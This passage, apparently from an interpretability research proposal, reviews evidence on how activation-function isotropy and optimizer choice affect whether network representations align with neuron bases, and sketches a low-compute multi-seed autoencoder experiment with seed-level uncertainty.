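*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* provides the evidence on isotropic functions by comparing how activations cluster in isotropic and anisotropic networks. Kapoor and colleagues' study of convolutional networks covers the elementwise half of the design and has the right control, but it does not vary the activation function or the optimizer. A small experiment on the residual stream compared Adam with SGD, but it measured kurtosis within each network and did not match coordinates between seeds.

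The full design would take little compute at a small scale. Ten seeds for each combination would require 40 autoencoders like Bird's, some of which had only 24 neurons in the measured layer. Even in a layer this small, a random rotation would reduce a perfect best-match score to about 0.45 if the neurons were uncorrelated, which leaves room to detect a moderate gap. Ten seeds give 45 pairs for each combination, but the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them, so the uncertainty should be calculated over seeds rather than pairs.
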